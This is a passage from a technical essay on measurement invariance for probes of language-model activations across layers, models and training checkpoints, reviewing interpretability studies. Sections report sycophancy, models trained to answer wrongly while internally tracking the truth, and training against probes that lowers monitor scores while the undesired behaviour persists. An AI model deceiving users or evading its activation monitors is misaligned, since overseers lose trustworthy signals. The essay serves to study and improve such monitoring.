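Belief, $\eta_{\ell i}$, has no subscript $j$ because all four probes are supposed to reflect it. The researcher fits a sequence of models to the scores from layers 10 and 30, each holding more parameters equal across the layers than the one before. Four probes at each of two layers give eight scores per statement, which supply 8 means, 8 variances and 28 covariances, or 44 observed numbers.

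| Model | Equal at both layers | Free parameters | Numbers left to test the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure only | 29 | 15 |
| Metric | Loadings | 26 | 18 |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | 23 | 21 |
| Strict | Loadings, intercepts and error variances | 19 | 25 |

These counts follow the convention Van de Velde and colleagues used for their teachers' questionnaires. They fixed one item's loading at 1 to set the units and, from the scalar step onwards, fixed the construct's average at zero on the first occasion only. The average at layer 30 is therefore free in the scalar model, and its estimate is the change in belief.

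The counts also include four correlations between errors, one for each probe. If the arithmetic probe gives unusually high scores to statements containing numerals at layer 10, it will probably do so at layer 30 too. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* allows errors on the same item to correlate across survey waves for a similar reason. Leaving out the correlations between a probe's errors would make the model fit badly or make belief look more stable across layers than it is.

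At each step, the researcher checks how much worse the fit has become. Van de Velde and colleagues treated a significant rise in misfit as the first sign of a problem. As further evidence, they looked for both a drop of more than 0.005 in the CFI and a rise of more than 0.010 in the RMSEA, two indices of fit. Those thresholds come from guidelines for samples of up to 300 people. Nobody has established equivalent thresholds for probes, which can score many thousands of statements, so it would be better to choose them using a simulation with known changes in the parameters.

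The probes must differ enough to count as separate indicators. If their weight vectors are nearly the same, they will agree almost perfectly at both layers, and the test will provide little information. If familiar statements are usually true in all four training sets, the shared construct may be a mixture of truth and familiarity, and the model can still fit perfectly. Klein's results suggest deliberately varying the relationship between truth and familiarity across training sets, for example by making the true statements more familiar than the false ones in one set and less familiar in another.

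If half the test statements are true and half are false, the difference between the two groups may account for most of the correlations between probes' scores. Two probes that respond to different correlates of truth would then appear to measure the same property. Repeating the analysis separately on the true and false statements shows whether the scores also correlate within each group.

No published study appears to have run a multi-indicator test of this kind across the layers of a language model. The closest work in AI applies invariance to other comparisons. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) considers personality tests given to people and to language models, and argues that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the models' personality, if they have one, works differently. Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance*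 writes out the same measurement model for scores of how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, and applies it across tasks, model sizes and sets of prompts.

### Four probes and three answers

A constructed example shows what the test can't decide. Suppose all loadings are 1 at both layers, so that metric invariance holds, and the four probes have these average scores:

| Probe | Layer 10 | Layer 30 | Change |
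|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Animals | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| History | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Full scalar invariance fails because the four averages did not move by the same amount, as they would have if only belief had changed. The researcher has to let some intercepts differ, and the reported change in belief depends on which ones.

| How the researcher sets the scale | Change in belief | Implied changes in the four intercepts |
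|---|---|---|
| Average of all four probes | +0.05 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| First three probes as anchors | +0.3 | 0, 0, 0, −1.0 |
| History probe as anchor | −0.7 | +1.0, +1.0, +1.0, 0 |

Three accounts reproduce the averages exactly. In one, belief stayed almost the same; in another, it rose; and in the third, it fell. In all three, the history probe falls by 1 point relative to the other probes. Without an anchor, this relative fall is the only change the averages establish.

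The first three probes are reasonable anchors if the probes' faults are independent, because one faulty probe is then more likely than three with faults of the same size. But probes with similar directions can share a fault. If the weight vectors for cities, arithmetic and animals overlap heavily and the one for history doesn't, the layers in between could add a single vector that raises the first three scores by 1 point while belief falls by 0.7. The cosines between the four weight vectors at each layer would show whether this is plausible. Three nearly identical probes should count as closer to one piece of evidence than three.

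The problem would remain even if all the probes agreed. Suppose the history probe had also risen by 0.3. The scalar model would then fit perfectly and estimate that belief rose by 0.3, but the averages would be the same if belief had stayed constant and all four intercepts had risen by 0.3. As Wallin and Huang put it for test items, a lack of relative change between two items doesn't establish that either is invariant. The scalar model assumes that the intercepts didn't all shift together, so passing the test can't confirm that assumption.

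### Anchors from outside the set of probes

To rule out a shift common to all the probes, a researcher needs a case where belief is known, or can reasonably be assumed, to be the same at both layers. Probes seem to have no established anchors of this kind, but there are a few candidates.

Meaningless statements are the simplest control. A model has no reason to believe or disbelieve "The blicket flows through Dax", so its belief should be zero at every layer, and any change in the score between layers should come from the intercept. This assumes that a layer shifts the scores of nonsense and real sentences equally, which may be false because unfamiliar words can produce unusual activations.

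Pairs of a statement and its negation are more promising. If belief is the log-odds that the model gives to a statement, coherence requires belief in "The Danube does not flow through Vienna" to be the negative of belief in "The Danube flows through Vienna". Apart from error, the statement then scores $\tau + \lambda\eta$ and its negation scores $\tau - \lambda\eta$, where $\eta$ is belief in the statement. The midpoint of the two scores is the intercept $\tau$, and half the difference between them is the loading $\lambda$ times belief.

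| | Statement | Negation | Midpoint | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 30 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

The statement's score has fallen by 1.4 points and crossed zero, but its negation's score has fallen by the same amount and is still lower. On this evidence, the intercept changed and the model didn't reverse its belief, since a reversal would have made the negation score higher than the statement. The pairs don't identify the loading, which is the probe's sensitivity to the belief. If half the gap between the two scores shrank from 0.8 to 0.4, either the belief or the probe's sensitivity could have halved.

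This anchor depends on coherence, which an intermediate layer need not have. Coherence is least plausible in early layers, before the model has combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. In Leung's experiment, the combination was fully readable only from layer 8 of 26. The word "not" may also shift the score by itself. If its effect changes between layers, half of that change will appear in the midpoint. Using pairs of antonyms, such as "above" and "below", instead of "not" would provide a check.

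Interventions might put probe scores from two layers on a common scale. A researcher could add a vector along the truth direction at each layer and measure how many points of probe score it takes to change the log-odds of the answer "true" by 1. However, the effect also depends on how much computation remains after that layer. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the preference direction had little effect above layer 35, even though probes could still use that direction. A weaker effect at a late layer therefore doesn't imply a weaker belief.

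As an easier substitute when comparing models, Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting the score that the same procedure gets on an untrained copy of each model. Doing this at each layer would show how much accuracy comes from the architecture and the input, as the untrained networks did for digits and parts of speech. It wouldn't anchor the intercepts, because an untrained model doesn't show how much the trained layers shift a score when belief stays constant.

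### Why a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality

After choosing an anchor, a researcher must still decide whether the remaining parameters are close enough to equal. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* includes a test across prompt templates. It compares the groups' average scores with a Welch ANOVA, a significance test that allows for unequal variances, and counts $p > 0.05$ as a pass.

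A large $p$-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. Requiring a large $p$-value also makes the comparison easier to pass with less data. Suppose the estimated difference between two intercepts is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The $p$-value is about 0.13, so the comparison passes, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.69. With a hundred times as many statements, the standard error would be 0.02, and a difference of only 0.05 would have a $p$-value of about 0.01 and fail.

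An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the difference is at least $\delta$ and that it is at most $-\delta$. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

$$-\delta < d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

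where $d$ is the estimated difference and SE its standard error. With a margin of 0.1, the difference of 0.3 has an interval from −0.03 to 0.63, so it fails to show equivalence. The difference of 0.05 has an interval from 0.02 to 0.08 and passes, even though it is statistically significant.

Klein used this procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, to decide which probes were equally accurate, with a margin of 0.01 in AUROC. Both kinds of disagreement with an ordinary test occurred when Klein compared a standard logistic probe with one fitted after removing the nuisance:

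| Comparison in Gemma-2-9B | Difference in AUROC | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | 0.004 | −0.003 to 0.012 | No | No |
| Negative review, first-person nuisance | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 | Yes | Yes |

For intercepts, the margin should depend on the claim. Intercept differences of up to 0.1 would hardly matter to a claim that belief fell by 0.7, but they could account for most of a fall of 0.15. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make any two layers count as equivalent. The standard errors should also include the uncertainty from training the probes.

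Other criteria in use are weaker than an equivalence test. Mechanistic Validity's measurement-invariance page counts a rank correlation above 0.9 between two conditions as strong invariance. If every score fell by 1.5 between layers, the rank correlation would still be 1. The page also calls for an item-by-item analysis of absolute scores. This could detect items that shift by different amounts, but without an anchor it could not detect a shift shared by all items.

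The same limit applies to equivalence tests on several probes. In the example with four probes, suppose the difference between any two of the changes for cities, arithmetic and animals has a standard error of 0.03. The 90% intervals for these differences run from about −0.05 to 0.05, well inside a margin of 0.1, so the researcher has shown that the three changes are equal to within that margin. The researcher still needs an outside anchor to tell whether belief rose by 0.3 or all three intercepts did.

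## Comparing probes across models and training stages

Comparing probe scores across two models is harder than comparing them across two layers of one model, because the axes of a residual stream are arbitrary and separately trained models don't share them. If both models have 4,096 numbers per activation, a truth probe from one will run on the other, but its scores will mean nothing. If one has only 2,048, the dot product isn't defined. The models may also have different numbers of layers, with no natural way to pair the layers.

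### When two models give identical outputs

At the last layer, theory says something about how the coordinates of two models are related. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give the same logits on every input. Let $h$ and $h^*$ be the final vectors in the two models, and $W$ and $W^*$ their unembedding matrices. Then

$$W^* h^* = W h$$

If every direction of $h^*$ affects the logits (that is, if $W^*$ has full column rank), we can solve for $h^*$:

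$$h^* = (W^{*\top}W^*)^{-1}W^{*\top}W\,h = M h$$

So one model's final vector is a fixed linear function of the other's. The matrix $M$ is invertible if $W$ also has full column rank and the first model's final vectors span the whole space. If the readouts include biases, the relation can be affine, with a constant shift $c$, so that $h^* = Mh + c$. These conditions are demanding. For example, they imply that the two models have the same width, since the logits vary in exactly as many independent directions as the final vectors have coordinates.

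If the activations of two models are related by $h^* = Mh + c$, with $M$ invertible, every linear probe on the first model has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights $w^* = M^{-\top}w$ and an adjusted constant. Suppose $h^* = (h_1 + h_2,\; 2h_2)$ and the first model's probe has weights (2, 0) and a constant of −4. It gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 2. In the second model, the same input produces the activation (4, 2). The counterpart, with weights (2, −1) and the same constant, also gives a score of 2, while the original weights would give 4.

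Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should contain each member's counterpart in an equivalent model. Otherwise a property could look readable in one model and unreadable in another that behaves identically. Linear probes meet this requirement. Lee and Kondor prove that, among finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, the only other families that meet it are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates do not. In one experiment, the $R^2$ of a quadratic probe limited to 50 terms fell to −18.3 after a random affine change of coordinates, where always predicting the average would give 0. The full quadratic probe had almost exactly the same scores before and after the change.

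Even when the family of probes stays the same, a method for choosing one from it may not give matching probes. If $M$ stretches the second coordinate tenfold, a difference of means of (2, 1) becomes (2, 10), but the counterpart of the original probe is (2, 0.1). Difference of means gives matching probes in general only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection, so two researchers who use it on behaviourally identical models could get different scores for the same statements. Logistic regression avoids this problem only if it has no penalty on the weights.

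The argument also applies only to the last layer. Earlier activations pass through more nonlinear layers before reaching the logits, and two models can compute the same answer in different ways. If one model retrieves "Vienna" at layer 10 and the other at layer 20, the second model's layer 15 may contain nothing that an affine map could match to the city the first has retrieved. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries. The theorem also assumes identical outputs, which separately trained models don't produce, but Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for outputs that nearly agree.

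Whether an affine map works in the middle layers must therefore be tested. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 copies of BERT, an early transformer, that differed only in their random seed. The shallow layers generally aligned better than the deep ones, and fine-tuning broke the alignment. They mapped between copies with invertible neural networks, which, unlike affine maps, can bend the space, so even good alignment is weaker evidence than an affine match would be.

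Lee and Kondor tested how well 11 probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B transfer between model families. They aligned only the directions those probes use, based on activations from both models on the same unlabelled text. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Property | Qwen-2.5-7B | Transferred to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 |
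| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 |

On a randomly initialised model, the transferred probes had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. The results are good evidence that much of what these probes detect has a counterpart in Mistral, with jailbreaking as a clear exception. But AUROCs can't show whether a toxicity score of 2 means the same amount of toxicity in both models.

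### Why 60% of depth is a convention

Researchers who compare middle layers across models usually pair them by relative depth. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so they would pair layer 22 of the 3B model with layer 17 of the 7B model, since each is about 60% of the way through.

Comparing models at the same relative depth assumes that every stage of computation takes proportionally more layers in a deeper model. Suppose two models of different depths both take 12 layers to compute whether a statement is true, and the deeper one uses its extra layers for something else. At 40% of depth, a researcher would probe layer 14 of the deeper model and layer 11 of the shallower one. The probe would succeed only in the deeper model, and the researcher might conclude that the shallower one doesn't represent truth.

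Another rule matches layers by their distance from the output, on the grounds that both models have to finish by preparing a prediction. Like matching by relative depth, it doesn't take the activations into account. It pairs layer 14 of the 28-layer model with layer 22 of the 36-layer model, whereas relative depth would pair it with layer 18.

### Learning which layers correspond

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the pairing from data. Their method, MATCHA, takes the last token's activations from every layer of a source model and predicts the activations at every layer of a target model. For each target layer $\ell$, it computes a weighted average of the source layers:

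$$\tilde h_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, h^{\text{source}}_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j} = 1$$

A second map, shared by all layers, converts this average into the target model's coordinates. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the prompt. The team trained both maps together to minimise the squared error of the predicted activations, using prompts from about 1,000 instruction-following conversations and no property labels.

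They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The weights mostly followed relative depth but departed from it around the middle of the network, especially when the models differed in depth. Each target layer used several neighbouring source layers. For models of equal depth, the activation nearest to MATCHA's prediction was the correct one for 83% of test prompts, compared with 73% for a version restricted to relative depth.

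The bands may appear simply because neighbouring layers of a residual stream have similar activations, and averaging several of them reduces noise. They don't necessarily mean that one model spreads over several layers what another does in a single layer. Sudakov and colleagues also suggest that the right pairing depends on the prompt, because two versions with fixed weights did worse. But in their appendix, a fixed average of the learned weights over held-out prompts had the lowest squared error of all the methods in 21 of the 42 pairs, against 15 for the prompt-dependent weights, though it failed badly in some of the others.

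For the probe test, one probe was trained at each layer of the target model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. The probe that did best on validation data was then applied to source activations mapped into the target's space. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Layer pairing | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (MATCHA) | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
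| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Counted back from the output | 0.647 | 0.634 | Not applicable |

The learned pairing raises AUROC by 0.03 or 0.04 in two of the groups and by only 0.004 in the third, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. All of these AUROCs are modest, and some of the transfer may not depend on the model's own state. Obscure questions are hard for most models, so a probe that responded to obscurity would transfer fairly well.

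The probe that works best on the target's own activations may not be the best one for mapped activations. Sudakov and colleagues therefore also re-selected the layer after alignment, using validation data from the mapped activations. For relative-depth maps into Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.662 with Llama-3.2-1B as the source, and from 0.680 to 0.763 with Qwen2.5-7B. For learned maps into Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.661 with one source model and fell from 0.641 to 0.635 with another.

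The chosen layer could also vary widely. After learned alignment, the best probe for Qwen2.5-3B was always between layers 24 and 27, whichever model supplied the activations. For Gemma-2-2B, it ranged from layer 3 to layer 20 of 26. Gemma's AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.66, so many layers were probably nearly tied. Still, anyone who took the best layer to be where Gemma represents the property would get a different answer for each source model.

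Re-selecting the layer based on probe performance is sensible when building a detector, but it complicates a comparison because probes from layers 3 and 20 may respond to different properties. With a many-to-many map, a transferred score also draws on several source layers, so it can't be assigned to a single depth in the source model.

### A metric-invariance test on models' answers

Researchers have run formal invariance tests on language models' answers rather than their activations. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave four models information about real survey participants and had the models answer a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire as each participant would. They compared these simulated respondents, which they call digital twins, with the real participants, and compared the models with one another, under seven conditions that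 varied how much information the models received about each person.

Their tests treat the questionnaire as a network in which two items are linked if their answers correlate after accounting for all the other items. Configural invariance requires the items to form the same clusters in both groups. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its cluster, and metric invariance requires each item's loading to be the same in both groups. Zhang and Ma counted an item as different if the gap between its loadings in the two groups fell outside the range that contained 95% of the gaps produced by randomly reassigning the data to groups.

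Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five clusters in all seven conditions, gpt-oss-120b in four, DeepSeek V4-Flash in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. Metric invariance held in no comparison between people and twins, and more than half of the items had unequal loadings. On a second questionnaire, with 60 items, fewer than half had unequal loadings. Richer information about the participants made the models' predictions more accurate but did not produce full metric invariance. Models can therefore predict answers accurately without equivalent measurement, much as probes can have a high AUROC without equal loadings.

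Zhang and Ma left out the scalar and strict tests. They argue that the twins' answers vary less than people's, which by itself would make the intercepts and error variances unequal. But lower variance doesn't necessarily have that effect, since a group can vary less in the trait while every item works the same way. If the intercepts do differ, that matters for comparing average personality scores. Adjusting the twins' answers to follow the human distribution didn't solve the problem either, since it lowered their correlations with the real participants' answers.

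None of this establishes whether the models represent personality in the same way internally. Two models could give equivalent answers from different representations, or have similar representations and answer differently because their developers trained them to present themselves differently. But researchers could adapt the design to activations by treating several truth probes in each model as the items and a shared set of statements as the respondents. An unequal loading would then mean that a probe is more closely tied to the other truth probes in one model than in the other.

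### Probes on checkpoints of one model

Checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training. They are easier to compare than separate models because they have the same layers and width, and each later checkpoint starts from the coordinates of an earlier one. A researcher can run a frozen probe on all of them without a map between their coordinates. The tuned lens transferred well from LLaMA to its chat version, Vicuna, but probes for particular properties often transfer less well.

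*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that monitor a model for things like private information. After fine-tuning, frozen probes lost accuracy, but probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of it. The study concludes that the signal usually survives but moves away from the frozen probe's direction. Safety fine-tuning left the probe for refusal and compliance comparatively stable, while fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes.

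Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through training on coding tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The performance of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell at every successive checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714 overall. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. The study warns against attributing that half to rotation and the rest to lost information. A refitted probe may succeed by using features that the original never used, and it may fail because the information, though still present, has become harder to read linearly.

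Drift can be much faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, fitted without labels to both checkpoints' activations on the same inputs, restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or shearing along roughly 16 to 64 directions. Testing only rotations would therefore have suggested that much of the information was gone.

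The same paper also describes a case where information really did disappear. When a model was trained to make its activations resemble their reconstruction from a probe, it lost content that the probe couldn't recover, and freshly trained probes were also less accurate.

Even a large drop in transfer may not mean that adaptation reorganised a model's representations. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted a model by training extra vectors to accompany its prompts. A probe trained under the original prompt had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.77 to 0.83 there, but only 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted activations. Padding of the same length degraded the probe similarly.

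### Separating drift in the probe from change in the model

A researcher can attribute a changed score to the model only after checking that the probe works at the first checkpoint. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted truth probes to 1,600 statements from four datasets and kept the layers where the training AUROC was at least 0.95. It then tested those probes on held-out data before applying them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model. The held-out test is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can separate its training statements using patterns that don't generalize.

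At the later checkpoint, the researcher scores the same statements with the frozen probe, with a realigned probe (the frozen one, applied after a map has converted the new activations into the old coordinates) and with a refitted probe. The pattern of AUROCs narrows down the explanation:

| Frozen | Realigned | Refitted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The direction still works, though the average score may have shifted |
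| Low | High | High | The coordinates drifted and the property is still readable |
| Low | Low | High | The model encodes the property differently, or the new probe detects something else |
| Low | Low | Low | The property is harder to read linearly, or the labels no longer match what the model represents |

If training was meant to change what the model represents as true, the labels can stop matching the model's representations. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that the Danube bypasses Vienna. A sound truth probe should now classify "The Danube flows through Vienna" as false, even though the statement is labeled true. Refitting on that label would train the new probe to classify the statement as true, which would hide the change. The researcher should therefore leave out every statement related to the fine-tuning when fitting the map and the new probe, and score those statements only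 afterwards.

Unrelated statements can also serve as reference statements, as they can between layers. Suppose the Vienna statement's frozen score falls by 3.5 points, while the scores of unrelated statements, both true and false, fall by 1 point on average. If drift affects all statements equally, the other 2.5 points are specific to the Vienna statement or to statements like it.

A control run helps test that assumption. The researcher trains another copy of the first checkpoint for the same number of steps on similar documents that don't mention the Danube, then scores the same statements. If the Vienna score falls by 3.5 points there too, the false claim wasn't the cause. Several control runs with different random seeds would show how much the score varies by chance.

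This procedure is least informative when the training used the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower their probe scores for harmfulness or dishonesty. It notes that a frozen probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour persists, so it also tested probes that were updated or retrained after each change to the model. A low score from any of these probes is partly a result of optimising for low scores. To find out whether the model has changed, a researcher would need to use a probe that played no part in the training and also check the model's behaviour.

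## When a change in the reading is a change in belief

Several studies report that a language model had the right answer in its middle layers and overrode it in later ones. There is good evidence that late layers can change which answer a model gives, but the evidence that they change a belief is much weaker and depends on which instrument the researchers used.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before each question. The examples had correct labels in one condition and systematically swapped labels in another, so that every positive review, for instance, was labelled "Negative". They conjectured that a model given swapped labels still represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one to match the examples, and they used the logit lens to see which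 label was most probable at each layer.

At early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels, but it then diverged at nearly the same depth for every task. In GPT-J, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones. The researchers then removed the late layers, or only parts of them. The table gives average accuracy with swapped labels over 14 datasets. Standard errors are about 1.5 points.

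| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raises its accuracy by ten points, and removing only the attention heads in those layers has almost the same effect. GPT2-XL gains less, 2.6 points without its late layers and 4.1 without their attention heads, and GPT-NeoX's accuracy changes by less than one standard error in every case. Even GPT-J recovers only 10 of the 28 points it lost to the swapped labels, which suggests that much of the harm has already happened by layer 16, where the cut was made.

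Halawi and colleagues also found five attention heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these heads narrowed the gap between the two conditions by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely changed it. This is strong causal evidence that late heads copy wrong labels into the output, but it doesn't show that a belief about the review changed. After 40 swapped examples, "Negative" fits the pattern, and a model could represent the review as positive at every layer and still output "Negative".

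In one sentiment dataset, accuracy in the middle layers was no better than chance when the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". The lens may therefore have been detecting an association between a cheerful review and the word "Positive" rather than an answer to the task.

As one precaution against shifts in the zero point, the researchers counted an answer on a two-class task as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. If a layer raises the score of "Positive" after every review, the median rises too and the accuracy stays the same.

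### Models trained to err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, they trained the models to answer "True" to a Bob prompt if the proposed sum was the correct one with its first digit raised by one. Paulo and colleagues later used the same design on Mamba.

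The team fitted a probe at each layer on Alice's prompts and applied it unchanged to Bob's. They computed AUROC only on questions where the two personas' answers differ, so a score of 1 means the probe tracks the truth and 0 means it tracks Bob's answers. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

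The model's final layer still carried the correct answer in readable form when the model gave Bob's answer. A new probe trained on Bob's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, reached an AUROC of 0.862 at that layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

A small model of the probe shows how both results can hold. Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $O$ be the answer the model is about to give, coded the same way, and suppose the score is

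$$s = aT + bO$$

On Alice's prompts $O = T$, so the score is $(a+b)T$ and the training data doesn't determine how the weight is split between $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ at layer 10, and $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ at layer 30. Both probes are perfect on Alice's prompts. When Bob's answer is wrong, $O = -T$, so the score is $0.8T$ at layer 10 and $-0.6T$ at layer 30. The reading changes sign between the layers although the model's representation of the truth is the same at both.

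These models may be easier to probe than ones that learned to err in some other way, because most of the fine-tuning changed the weights only through small low-rank additions. When the team fine-tuned all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on hard questions, compared with 76% when the same models were fine-tuned with low-rank additions.

### Sycophancy by layer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put remarks like "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. The remarks always named a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled the four options' scores at each layer so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

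Neither the right answer nor the user's stood out in Llama's first ten layers. The model began to favor the user's answer over the right one at around layer 19. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues note that the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt included an opinion. On this evidence, the opinion prevented that preference from forming, so later layers had nothing to override.

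The rescaling hides how strong any preference is. Scores of 2.01, 2, 2 and 2 become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and so do scores of 9, 2, 2 and 2. The user's remark mentions a letter, which might raise that letter's score whether or not the model is persuaded. A prompt that mentions "B" without endorsing it would test this. Mentioning the letter can't fully explain the final answers, because models agreed less when the prompt attributed the same opinion to a third person.

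To test for causation, the team swapped activations between prompts with and without the opinion. Putting the neutral activation into the opinion prompt cut Llama's agreement by 36%. But they made the swap at layer 32 of a 32-layer model, which is close to swapping the finished output, so it can't show where the answer changed.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used a separate tuned lens for each of three models. At every layer, they took the score of the answer the model gives without a biasing remark and subtracted the score of the sycophantic answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the prompt had no biasing remark, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. When it had one, the final layer often leaned towards the sycophantic answer before the model had written anything. Here too, the right answer didn't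 gain a lead in the middle layers that it later lost.

Both studies track answer tokens, which limits what a flat curve can show. A model might represent "Vienna" as the answer at layer 12 but not link it to option C until layer 20. The lens score for "C" would be flat between those layers.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from probes, that a misleading hint had erased the right answer. The study trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to identify the correct option from prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts in which a board-certified physician recommends a wrong one. On questions where the model chose the physician's option, the probes' accuracy fell below chance. The equation for $s$ predicts the same result without any erasure, because if a probe partly tracks the answer the model is about to give, it will confidently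 pick the physician's option. A probe refitted on the hinted prompts would show whether the right answer is still readable.

In other settings, refitted probes have found the right answer where the model's output was wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where the model had chosen the wrong value, and it recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe classified validity correctly in 89.8% of trials on which the model itself scored 50%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4, reached 0.95 by layer 16 and then levelled off, whereas erasure would make it fall in later layers. But part of the signal had little to do with reasoning, because a probe given only the candidate conclusion still reached 0.817.

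Character counting is a clearer case of late suppression. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that probes could recover the number of characters while late layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. The final layer's MLP alone removed about 7.5% of that answer's probability. These measurements are close to the output, where the lens's coordinates are most likely to be right. They show that the late layers suppress the answer token, but the count itself may remain intact.

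### What each conclusion requires

The studies' conclusions depend on different things staying constant, and in some studies the important comparison is between prompts rather than layers.

| Study | Instrument | Conclusion | Invariance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Fixed lens | The right label does better midway than at the end | Configural between layers |
| Mallen and colleagues | Probe refitted at each layer, frozen between personas | Middle layers carry the truth whatever the output | Configural between personas |
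| Wang and colleagues | Fixed lens, rescaled at each layer | The user's answer overtakes the right one | Scalar between the two answers' scores |
| Feng and colleagues | Fitted lens | A preference appears late | Scalar between layers |
| *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* | Probe refitted at each layer, frozen between prompts | The hint erases the right answer | Configural between prompts |
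| *Attention Deficits in Language Models* | Probe fitted at the last layer | The right value is present | None between layers |
| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* | Probe refitted at each layer | A judgement of validity forms by the middle layers | Configural between layers |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Probes, and answer scores by layer | Late layers suppress an encoded count | Configural between the probe and the answer score |

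Saying that one answer overtakes another means comparing levels, so the two scores need the same zero point. The tuned lens nearly meets this requirement between layers, but only for its prediction of the output. Interpreting the size of a drop in accuracy as a weakening of belief also requires equal loadings and equal error variances.

### Separating the rival explanations

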